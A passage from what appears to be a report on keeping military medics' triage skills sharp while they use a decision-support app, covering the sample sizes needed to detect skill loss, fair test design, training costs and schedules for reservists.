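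Under the same assumptions, a smaller unit of ten medics could detect only a fall in accuracy of about 17 percentage points or more. Detecting a fall from 80 to 75 per cent takes about 1,090 decisions per period, even before the correction. Detecting a rise in under-triage from 5 to 10 per cent takes about 430 decisions before the correction and 840 after it. Several units would therefore need to combine their results to monitor the most dangerous errors.

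A 20-casualty test gives only a rough estimate of one medic's accuracy. A medic whose true accuracy is still 80 per cent has about a one in five chance of getting 14 or fewer right. An instructor should retest a medic with a low score before concluding that they have lost skill.

The tests must also be equally hard. One way to ensure this is to prepare three sets of casualties, give each set to a third of the medics at each test, and rotate the sets so that every medic eventually sees all three. A harder set would then affect every test date equally.

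Ordinary forgetting could also cause a real fall, and the unit should give a refresher whatever the cause. To find out whether the app contributed, the unit would need to compare its medics with similar medics who did the same drills but had not yet received the app.

### Cost, lost time and reservists

The sample year takes 12.5 hours per medic, less than 1 per cent of a full-time working year. Apart from the live exercise, the main expense may be writing the cases. Each medic would see 240 simulated casualties in the tests and drills, and would start to recognise cases if the unit reused a small set. An army could write one large collection of cases for all its units and reserve some for tests.

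Triage drills also take time from treatment practice, but the longer ones can cover both if medics apply real tourniquets to mannequins while they sort. A unit whose medics can't reliably stop bleeding should train them to do so before adding more triage drills.

Reservists have much less time, since most in the US train one weekend a month and about two weeks a year. They could do the short monthly drills at home, hold the live exercise during the two-week period, and do two of the longer drills instead of four. With the qualification and the three tests, this schedule would take 4.5 hours of weekend training in the first year.

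Home practice can't replace the tests, because some people will use software even when told not to, as a quarter or more of the developers did in Shen and Tamkin's pilots. If a reserve unit can spare only an hour twice a year, it could spend half of each session on an unaided test and half on a drill with wrong advice. The test would show whether home practice was working.

Reservists called up for deployment should requalify during their preparation. Those who fail should keep the app, because without it their casualties would have neither good software nor a skilled medic. They need a refresher and a retest. Until they pass, the unit should pair them with a medic who has already passed.
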